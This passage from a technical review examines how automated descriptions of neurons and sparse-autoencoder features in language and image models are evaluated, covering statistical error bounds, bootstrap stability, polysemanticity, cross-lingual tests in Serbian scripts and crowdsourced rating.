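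Better descriptions probably explain some of the rise. Cammarata describes a neuron in a large language model that was active on "pr", on some Bengali text and on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. He decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. A describer that only read the passages would have had little chance of finding this, and three such describers might well have agreed that the activation was noise.

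The looser criterion probably explains some of it too. One of his examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than an expensive alternative. If concepts this specific are allowed, a determined describer could find a single meaning for many mixtures. In the Qwen audit, about 7% of poles have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These and the 90% account for nearly all poles, which leaves no category for a pole with two unrelated jobs. A true mixture would have to count as "not yet understood", in line with Cammarata's view that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

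According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He says several of the examples still look polysemantic and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of a neuron, since it may do something else in combination with other neurons. A correct description of a neuron's main meaning could leave that out.

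Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in *Media Monitor* (2026). Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90%, because researchers could know the main meaning of most neurons without knowing how they work together. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Dean Ball, one of the enthusiasts, conceded in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may well be wrong.

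Other research partly supports the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations. This is a reason to study neurons directly, but it doesn't show that one phrase can describe each neuron. Puri and colleagues used the same pipeline for neurons and SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Neurons had higher clarity (0.67 against 0.57), but SAE features had higher purity (0.69 against 0.61). *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that polysemantic neurons are widespread.

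Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay. Researchers could run a direct test on the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons by judging GPT-4's old descriptions by the new criterion and scoring the new descriptions by simulation. This would separate the effect of better descriptions from that of a looser standard. A second team could describe the same neurons without seeing the first team's answers. Both teams should also receive some false neurons, made by mixing the activating passages of two real ones. If the teams found one main meaning in most of the false neurons too, the 70% figure would be weak evidence about GPT-2 XL.

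## Statistical theory and resampling of the example inputs

A describer with enough candidate phrases can find one that fits almost any set of activating passages, partly by luck. This is easiest to analyse when the describer chooses from a fixed list of concepts, as many methods for image networks do. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat this choice as statistical estimation. They derive limits on how misleading the chosen concept can be, and resample the inputs to see whether a different concept would have been chosen. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) take a similar view of circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour, and find that small changes in the data yield very different circuits.

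### The best match on a finite sample

Yan and colleagues describe the unit and the concept as functions of the input. The unit's function f gives its activation, and the concept's function c gives the probability that the concept is present, according to human labels or another model. A similarity measure compares the two functions, for example by the share of inputs on which they agree. The true similarity, sim(f, c), is the value of this measure over the whole population of inputs. Researchers only have an estimate from n inputs, ŝim(f, c). They choose ĉ, the concept in the list C with the highest estimate.

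Searching for a human label that matches part of a network can lead to overfitting, just as training a network to match human labels can.

The AUC, which Yan and colleagues call AUROC, is the probability that a unit is more active on an input with a given concept than on one without it. Suppose a list contains 1,000 concepts, each present in 10 of 10,000 inputs and none related to the unit. The measured AUC for any one concept will usually lie between 0.32 and 0.68, but if the concepts occur independently of one another, the highest of the 1,000 AUCs will typically be nearly 0.8.

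The theorem limits this kind of luck. Let r(δ) be an error margin that the estimate for a single concept exceeds with a probability of at most δ. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every concept c in C.

The proof uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If each of 1,000 estimates has at most a 0.00005 chance of exceeding its margin, the chance that at least one does is at most 0.05.

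A corollary compares the chosen concept ĉ with the truly best concept c*. Writing r for the margin in the theorem and leaving out f,

sim(ĉ) ≥ ŝim(ĉ) − r ≥ ŝim(c*) − r ≥ sim(c*) − 2r.

The middle step holds because ĉ has the highest estimate. The chosen concept is therefore at most 2r worse than the best one. It may still have a different meaning, since "late trains" and "public transport" could have nearly equal similarity to a unit.

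The best concept on the list may still be a poor match for the neuron. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses a significance test that accounts for the number of concepts. It gives each concept a surprisal, which is high when few neurons match the concept as well as the tested neuron does. The neuron's selectivity s for a concept is that concept's share of the total surprisal. If the neuron prefers no concept, the chance that its selectivity for a given concept is at least s is (1 − s)^(|C| − 1), where |C| is the number of concepts. With 1,000 concepts, a selectivity of 0.01 is ten times the average share, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.000044. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 1,000 concepts reaches that selectivity is at most 0.044.

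### Common and rare concepts

For accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree, the margin is

r = √[ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n)].

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or about 0.023, so the chosen concept is within 0.046 of the best. The margin grows slowly with the number of concepts, because |C| appears inside a logarithm. It would be 0.014 for one concept and 0.030 for a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

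For AUC, the margin also depends on ρ, the share of inputs that contain the concept:

r = √[ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)].

If the concept appears in 1 input in 1,000, the margin r rises to about 0.73. A measured AUC of 0.95 would then guarantee only that the true AUC is at least 0.22, which is worse than chance. Reducing the margin to 0.023 would take about ten million inputs.

For other measures, only some of the inputs affect the estimate. The table assumes that the unit is active on 500 of the 10,000 inputs and that the concept is present in 10.

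| Measure | Inputs that limit the precision | r |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Share of active inputs that contain the concept | 500 | 0.10 |
| Intersection over union (IoU): inputs with both, divided by inputs with either | 500 to 510 | 0.10 |
| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUC | About 10 | 0.73 |

Yan and colleagues call the second measure precision and the fourth recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by the same three researchers, swaps these names, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing the two papers.

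These margins are worst cases, and actual errors are usually smaller. In simulations, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy was the quickest measure to estimate for both a common and a rare concept, while AUC was much slower for the rare one. When they simulated choosing among 1,000 concepts, the gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts. They also varied the number of images from 100 to 50,000 on a real image network, where the labels for one neuron included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and those for another included "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles".

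### Why accuracy is a poor choice for rare concepts

A measure can be easy to estimate because it hardly depends on the description. Suppose the delay unit is active on 1 passage in 1,000. A description that applies to no passage predicts that the unit is always inactive, which is right 99.9% of the time, while a perfect description would always be right. This difference of 0.001 is far smaller than the margin of 0.023, and a researcher would need about 21 million inputs for this bound to guarantee that the better description scores higher.

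The simulation with the rare concept shows how much the measures can differ. The unit is active on 5% of inputs, the concept is present in 0.1%, and the unit responds to 90% of the inputs that contain the concept. Accuracy is 0.951, compared with 0.950 for a description that never applies. The AUC is about 0.93 if ties count half, even though the concept accounts for less than 2% of the unit's activity. Only the IoU, at 0.018, reflects how little of the unit's behaviour the concept describes.

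*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests measures by damaging descriptions that are known to be good. One test makes the concept too narrow by removing a random half of its labels. The other makes it too broad by adding as many random labels as it originally had. A usable measure's score should fall by more than 0.001 in both tests. Accuracy fell for only 24% of real units in the first test and 70% in the second. AUC fell for 95% in the first but only 59% in the second, so it often fails to penalise broad descriptions. Pearson correlation, IoU, average precision and two other measures passed both tests.

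Correlation passed only when the inputs were a random sample. With top-and-random sampling, which Bills and colleagues used for most of their scores, the correlation fell for only 60% of units when the description became too broad, and balanced accuracy fell for only 54%. Among the measures in the table, IoU is probably the best compromise, since it passes both tests and its margin stays moderate unless both the unit and the concept are rare.

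### Bootstrap sets of concepts

The theorem limits the error in the chosen concept's score, but it doesn't show whether other inputs would have led to a different choice. Van der Ben and colleagues studied this by drawing new passages. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how a result would vary between samples when only one sample is available:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the original n, with replacement. Some inputs appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.
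2. Run the describer on the new inputs and record the concept it returns.
3. Repeat this K times and count how often each concept appears.
4. Add concepts to a set, the most frequent first, until they account for a fixed number of runs, such as 95 of 100.

Suppose 100 runs on the delay unit return "late trains" 62 times, "delays" 24 times, "railways" 11 times and "timetables" 3 times. The set contains the first three concepts, which account for 97 runs. A researcher who ran the describer once would report only one concept.

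A second theorem guarantees that the set probably contains the right concept if that concept is on the list and its true similarity exceeds that of every other concept by some margin Δ. The larger Δ is relative to r, the more likely the right concept is to win each run. The main text and the appendix give different formulas for the guarantee, but a simple example shows the reasoning. If a set accounts for 95 of 100 runs, a concept outside it won at most five. If the right concept has at least a 20% chance of winning each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it wins five or fewer is at most about 1 in 50,000.

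The runs are not independent, however, because they all reuse the same original inputs. If those inputs include no late flights, no resample will include any. The proof assumes that each run uses a new sample from the population, so the coverage is approximate.

The required margin can also be impossible to reach. In the earlier example of AUC and a rare concept, Δ would have to be 1.25 for the theorem to guarantee even a 20% chance of winning, but AUC only runs from 0 to 1. Near-synonyms on the list cause a similar problem, because neither can beat the other by much. The sets still show how much the choice varies, even where the guarantee does not apply.

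### Results on image networks

Yan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to three image networks and two describers, NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect. NetDissect compares a neuron's activations with image regions that people have labelled. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose a concept from a list. Each analysis used 100 resamples.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
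|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs that return the most frequent concept** | | | |
| NetDissect | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| **Average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs** | | | |
| NetDissect | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

NetDissect is the more stable describer on two networks and much less stable on the third, so stability depends on the combination of describer and network. Yan and colleagues suggest that NetDissect is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses location in the image. That can't fully explain the difference, because NetDissect also uses location on ConvNeXt, where it returns its most frequent concept in only 28% of runs. Low figures like this can overstate the instability, because the count treats near-synonyms as different concepts.

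The method takes little extra computation for describers of this kind because the network processes the images only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 resamples took about 65 seconds on top of the 212 seconds needed to compute the activations. With a list of 20,000 words instead of 1,198 concepts, the 100 resamples took 349 seconds.

### Several correct descriptions of one unit

When a bootstrap set contains several concepts, there may be too few inputs to identify the right one, or the unit may respond to more than one concept. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, allow for the second possibility by giving each unit several descriptions. They take 1,000 excerpts from across the top 1% of a unit's activations and use k-means to sort them into five groups of similar texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group from its 20 most activating excerpts.

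Like FADE's clarity, their score compares the unit's activations on newly written texts with its activations on random texts. It is an AUC computed from 1,000 random texts and ten texts that Gemini writes from the description.

The appendix of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives several descriptions of neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. They include numbers and time periods (AUC 0.99), personal experiences or opinions (0.98), and indefinite articles before certain nouns (0.99). If one sample set came mainly from text matching the first description and another from text matching the second, the describer would write two unrelated descriptions, and both would score almost perfectly. A G-study would count this disagreement as sample-set error, although neither description is wrong.

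These scores don't prove that the patterns are separate. People who recount personal experiences often use numbers and indefinite articles, so a single pattern could produce all three scores. Texts that contain only one of these features would be a better test.

K-means also returns five groups whether or not the unit has five meanings. For a feature in Gemma that responds to time, all five descriptions mention time. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar a unit's descriptions are and treat high similarity as a sign of a single meaning. Seven students who described the same groups for eight units mostly agreed with these measurements. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues) chooses the number of groups automatically, but only for image networks.

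Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with methods that write one description per unit, using about 60 units from each model.

| Average AUC | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best method with one description | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

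The top row has the same selection problem as choosing the best concept from a list. When the researchers gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions of other neurons, the best of the five averaged 0.65, about the same as GPT-4's original descriptions of the correct neurons. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, which still leaves a considerable gain.

PRISM shows little or no advantage for SAE features. One possible reason is that many features are active in fewer than 1% of excerpts, so the top 1% for such a feature would include excerpts on which it is inactive.

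The scores also depend heavily on which model writes the test texts. When Qwen3 32B replaced Gemini, PRISM's best-of-five average for GPT-2 XL fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the average for GPT-4's descriptions fell from 0.64 to 0.54. Kopf and colleagues emphasise that PRISM still ranked first, but its average fell by 0.27, more than its original lead of 0.21.

Two different descriptions of a neuron are not always both correct. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used NetDissect to label 123 neurons with each of two image collections, and 60 neurons got very different labels. One was labeled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. A neuron that responded to both concepts should have scored reasonably well on both, but the score for the label from the other collection was usually below 0.04, the standard threshold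 for detecting a concept. In most of these cases, therefore, the two labels were probably not parts of a fuller description.

### Free text and dependent passages

Yan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated data and image networks, with fixed lists of concepts. When a language model writes the description, the corollary no longer guarantees that the result is close to the best, because the model proposes a phrase after reading a few passages instead of scoring every phrase and keeping the best. The number of possible phrases is a smaller problem. There are about 10⁴³ sequences of ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000, but with 10,000 inputs, allowing all of them would raise the margin for accuracy only from 0.023 to 0.072.

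If the description is fixed before the test passages are drawn, the margin of error doesn't need the union bound. At 95% confidence, the margin for accuracy is 0.30 with 20 independent passages and 0.10 with 200. Van der Ben and colleagues used 20 passages in their detection scoring, and Paulo and colleagues used 200 in theirs. Typical errors are smaller than these margins, but the standard error can still be as high as 0.11 with 20 passages.

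The theory also assumes that inputs are independent draws from the population of interest. Neighbouring tokens share a context, and passages from one document share a topic, so 10,000 passages of 32 tokens contain far less information than 320,000 independent inputs would. Researchers could partly correct for this dependence by resampling whole documents. Resampling within one corpus cannot show how well a description would perform on another corpus or in another language.

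The bootstrap would also take more work with a language model as describer, because 100 resamples require 100 new descriptions, and someone then has to decide which of them mean the same thing. The sample sets might also vary little. Each resample contains about 63% of the original passages, so if the describer always sees the ten most activating passages in a resample, they will usually come from roughly the top 16 in the original set.

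## Tests of descriptions on new inputs

The description "words saying that a train is running late" implies that the delay unit should be active on any text about a late train and inactive on everything else. Held-out passages from among the unit's strongest activations in the same corpus test only part of this, because they resemble the passages the describer saw. Researchers have therefore also tested descriptions on other corpora, on sentences written for the purpose and on translations.

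### The interpretability illusion

The problem is older than automated descriptions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could seem to represent a single, simple concept when it represented something far more complex.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to two causes. First, common corpora cover only narrow slices of the sentences that English allows, so a description that is convincing on one corpus could fail on another. Second, if similar sentences lie close together in BERT's internal space, the top sentences for almost any direction will resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. SAE features are also directions in a model's internal space, so there is no obvious reason why they should avoid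 the problem, and in experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, changing the corpus did make the features' scores unreliable.

### Precision, recall and the "don't stop" feature

Precision is the share of inputs matching a description that also activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating inputs that match the description. A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that misses some of what activates the unit has low recall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an overly broad description from Bills and colleagues. The feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" still got a high score.

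Suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only in the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", and that 50 of the 1,000 passages containing "stop" in a corpus contain one of these phrases. The description "the word 'stop'" then has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. In top-and-random scoring, the scorer would correctly predict activity on "stop" in the top passages, and the random passages would probably not contain the word.

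Gao and colleagues expect this failure to get worse as SAEs grow, because features become more specific. They wanted to measure precision directly but found simulation with GPT-4 too expensive, so they used descriptions written as word patterns with wildcards, which a computer can match against large amounts of text. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. These patterns take little compute to check but can express only very simple ideas.

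### "All and only"

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, treating each as a claim that the neuron is active on every input that fits the description and on no others. They randomly sampled 300 neurons from those whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, while OpenAI reported just over 1,000 in its summary.

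To test the "all" part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one into a sentence. To test the "only" part, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Even for GPT-4's most confident descriptions, then, the neuron was inactive on more than a third of the inputs that should have activated it. Recall is harder to interpret because it depends on how many sentences came from each of the two sources, so it doesn't measure how much of the neuron's activity in ordinary text the description covers. The descriptions were still informative. When Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons, the F1 score, which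 combines precision and recall, fell from 0.56 to zero.

They explain the gap between these results and the high original scores with a calculation. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random test passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the error would nearly always go unnoticed. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1. This is weaker evidence against the score than it may seem, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

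Some of the errors were systematic. One neuron, described as active on days of the week, was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended to be inactive on days that did not follow "on". Huang and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions and found that at least six missed that the neuron was also active on opposites, such as "above" as well as "below". More often, the neuron was active on something coherent but unrelated to its description. They also tested the neurons' effects separately, by replacing activations with those from another sentence. On most tasks, this changed the model's answers no more often for neurons chosen by their descriptions than for randomly chosen neurons.

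### One sentence in four forms

All these tests used English. Translation allows a stricter test, because it can change every word of a sentence without changing the meaning. Serbian is especially useful, since people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one into the other. "The train is late" is "Voz kasni" in Latin script and "Воз касни" in Cyrillic. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used the two scripts to test the descriptions of SAE features in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

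The material was 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Professional translators had produced the Russian and Serbian versions. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each English sentence and translated the paraphrase, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian ones.

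Karne first compared which features were active at the end of each text. The Jaccard overlap between the active features of an English sentence and those of its Russian paraphrase averaged 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Since the paraphrases share no script or wording with the originals, the higher overlap suggests that many features follow meaning to some extent.

To enter the main test, a feature had to meet two conditions:

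1. It was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of the same sentence.
2. Its description on Neuronpedia concerned content, and not spelling, formatting or a particular language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the descriptions, and this step removed a third of them.

Each feature-sentence pair that met both conditions counts as one case. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the feature is inactive on another version of the sentence. For example, if the delay unit is active on "The train is late" and on its Russian paraphrase, that is one case. If the unit is also active on "Voz kasni" but not on "Воз касни", the case counts as a miss for the Cyrillic version but not the Latin one.

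The table gives the miss rates Karne found at the four layers (out of 62) that had descriptions on Neuronpedia, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian, Latin | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% (12.4–18.6) | 16.6% (12.5–22.0) | 21.3% (15.7–29.0) | 20.8% (15.8–27.5) | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) |
| 31 | 9.2% (7.0–11.7) | 13.7% (11.4–16.6) | 22.6% (20.4–25.1) | 20.4% (18.2–23.4) | 1.11 (1.01–1.20) |
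| 40 | 9.1% (7.7–10.5) | 15.6% (14.0–17.3) | 25.9% (23.4–28.7) | 22.2% (19.9–24.6) | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| 53 | 7.3% (5.8–9.0) | 15.4% (13.3–17.6) | 34.6% (30.7–38.6) | 25.6% (22.1–29.6) | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about 30% of the time on average, four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. The intervals come from resampling the features but not the 300 sentences, so they don't show how much the rates would change with other sentences.

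The factor of four is probably too high. Every feature had already been active on the English original, which gives the English paraphrase an advantage because the two share some words. The Russian original has the same advantage, because the Russian paraphrase was part of the selection. Serbian does not, so Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Selecting features on English and Serbian and testing them on Russian would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

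The layers are also not quite comparable, because the features selected at layer 16 were active on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, compared with about one in twenty at layer 53. A feature that is active on so much text will often be active on the Serbian version by chance. However, greater selectivity alone can't explain the trend with depth, since it should also have raised the miss rate for English paraphrases, and that rate fell by half.

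### Cyrillic and Latin

Neither Serbian script was used to select the features, so comparing the two avoids the selection problem. At layer 16, the scripts showed no clear difference. At layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic 35% more often than Latin in otherwise identical sentences. The ratio was nearly the same (1.36) for the Serbian paraphrases and for features selected by descriptions from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Features also missed Cyrillic more often in every group of topics, and in the deepest layers tested of two smaller Gemma models (ratios of 1.18 and 1.33).

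Script still mattered less than this might suggest, since the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence had an average feature overlap of 0.73 across all layers. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found much lower overlap in Gemma 2 2B when they converted text in other languages into Latin letters. They compared only features associated with a particular language, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Their converted text was also mostly unnatural, whereas Serbs write in both scripts.

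Karne suggests that features work best on the forms that are most common in training data. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%, and perhaps 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. The miss rates rise as the forms become rarer, but they also rise with the number of tokens per word, which is 1.2 for English, 1.9 for Russian, 2.0 for Serbian in Latin script and 2.3 in Cyrillic. Karne found that differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in feature overlap between the two Serbian scripts, but averaged over all layers and did not use the miss rates. Tokenization could therefore still contribute to the gap at layer 53.

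A more serious limitation is that a feature counted as active only if it was active on the last token of the sentence, which would usually be the full stop. The delay unit could be strongly active on "касни" and still count as a miss. Using the last token separated related from unrelated sentences better than averaging over tokens or taking the maximum, but people who search for text with a feature normally look at every token. Until someone recalculates the miss rates with all tokens, they show only that features are less consistently active at the end of relevant sentences in Serbian, not that the features fail to respond to the concept anywhere in the sentence.

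### Three explanations for a failure

The miss rate is also a weak measure of the descriptions' quality, because the descriptions affect only which features are included. When Karne dropped the second condition and kept features with any kind of description, the ratios between the scripts were similar. To check the descriptions directly, Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The description fit the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases (interval 82–96%), but the concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58% (46–70%).

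In the other 25 cases, the description was right about the Serbian sentence, since the concept was absent and the feature was inactive. But it failed to predict the feature's activity on the English and Russian versions. Such cases suggest that the description is noisy, meaning that it captures only part of what the feature responds to and might have come out differently with other examples. Nobody checked the cases without a miss, so it isn't known whether the concept was absent equally often in those.

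One feature, described as "mice", was active on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. A noisy description can't explain the difference between the two Serbian versions, since the description, the sentence and the meaning are the same in both. The better explanation is that a description can be accurate within its original domain and unreliable outside it. "Mice" seems a reasonable description of that feature for most of the text that a describer would see.

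The remaining possibility is that the unit responds to surface form, such as particular words that usually accompany the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this for features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, which other researchers had taken as signs of reasoning. They inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, if small effects are counted. In the main results, only 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

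Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples for 248 features that did not respond to inserted tokens. Gemini wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that left the feature almost inactive. None of the 248 features passed. But Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples per feature, and a search that persistent might find counterexamples for any feature. Running the same search on features with a well-established meaning would show how often it wrongly rejects a feature.

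### A design that separates them

A feature may respond so inconsistently to similar text that no description could predict its activity on new inputs. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test this consistency without using descriptions. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of those activate the feature. Of 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Chance may explain some of the 82, since a feature that is active on 70% of such passages would be active on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, but it is unlikely to explain the 23.

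People who didn't know which passages were which rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. Poor passages therefore don't explain the failures. A better description wouldn't help much for such features, because the features themselves are inconsistent. Tian and colleagues also found in early trials that adding an automated description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

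A full test would combine this control with new descriptions and with passages that separate the concept from its usual wording. For the delay unit, "The 8:15 still hasn't turned up" contains the concept without the words "late" or "delayed", and "The late driver's widow took the train" contains a usual word without the concept. People would confirm whether the concept is present without seeing the activations, and the researcher would record activations on every token. The three explanations lead to different results:

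| Test | Noisy description | Accurate only in its original domain | Unit responds to surface form |
|---|---|---|---|
| New descriptions from other passages in the same corpus | Some predict the activations better | No improvement | No improvement unless they name the wording |
| Concept in unusual wording, same language | Mixed results that a better description predicts | Active | Inactive |
| Usual wording without the concept | No particular pattern | Inactive | Active |
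| Concept in another language or script | Mixed results that a better description predicts | Often inactive | Inactive unless the wording carries over |

More than one explanation can apply to the same unit, so studies should report results for each unit, not only averages. Much of the material already exists, since Karne has released all 3,600 texts, including the paraphrases, translations and unrelated sentences for comparison. The main gaps are sentences that use a concept's typical words without expressing the concept, and second descriptions written from different passages.

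## Human and language-model raters as sources of error

Nearly every test of a description relies on a person or a language model to judge which texts fit it, and van der Ben and colleagues never varied this rater. Raters' mistakes lower the score of even a perfect description.

For detection scoring, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a scorer says yes to a share t of the passages that really fit the description and to a share u of those that don't. If a perfect scorer would give the description a balanced accuracy of B, the measured value is

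½ + (t − u)(B − ½),

as long as the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to the unit's activations. A scorer that gets 13% of each kind wrong has a t − u of 0.74. It would give a perfect description 0.87, and a description that deserves 0.70 would get 0.65. If t − u were the same for every unit, the scores would move closer together but the units would keep their order. In practice, some concepts are harder to recognise than others, so a unit with an accurate description of an obscure pattern can rank below one with a mediocre description of a familiar pattern.

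### A crowdsourced test on image neurons

For *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge descriptions of neurons in two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. In each task, a worker saw one description and 15 images and selected the images that contained the described concept. In a pilot reported in the study's first version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), workers were wrong about 13% of the time on neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

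Earlier human studies had mostly asked whether a description matched the images that activate a neuron most. This tests recall but not precision, so "animal" could score as well as "lizard". Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Having three workers label every image would cost about $600 per description, and a small random sample would often miss rare concepts. If a concept is present in 1 image in 1,000, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of not including it.

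They therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for this. The most informative images are those on which the neuron is unusually active and the concept is probably present. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplied a rough guess of where the concept was present. If p(x) is an image's probability of selection under uniform sampling and q(x) its probability under the new scheme, the estimate from n images is

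ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · āᵢ · c̄ᵢ,

where āᵢ is the activation and c̄ᵢ the workers' label, both standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An image with 20 times the usual chance of selection therefore counts one twentieth as much.

The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In simulations with 180 images, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% of the true value to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts it could barely recognise, the error stayed at 27%.

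Each rating cost $0.004, including fees. With a budget of about $2.20 per description, Oikarinen and colleagues chose 180 images and three workers per image, for an expected error of 20% to 25%. With a smaller budget, fewer workers per image would have been better. Researchers can use a D-study to calculate this kind of trade-off. The study covered five description methods and 100 neurons from each network, so the ratings must have cost about $2,200 in total.

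### Combining noisy votes

An error rate of 13% is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept and the neuron is active on exactly those 50. With one worker per image, the workers would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500, and the measured correlation would be 0.07 instead of 1. A majority vote of three workers would raise it only to 0.14.

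Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. If η is the error rate, a yes vote multiplies the odds that the concept is present by (1 − η)/η, or 6.7, and a no vote divides them by the same number. The starting odds come from a prior, which is either 5% for every image or SigLIP's estimate for each one. The table shows how much the prior matters.

| Votes | Same prior for all images (5%) | SigLIP's estimate is 0.1% | SigLIP's estimate is 50% |
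|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | 94% | 23% | 99.7% |
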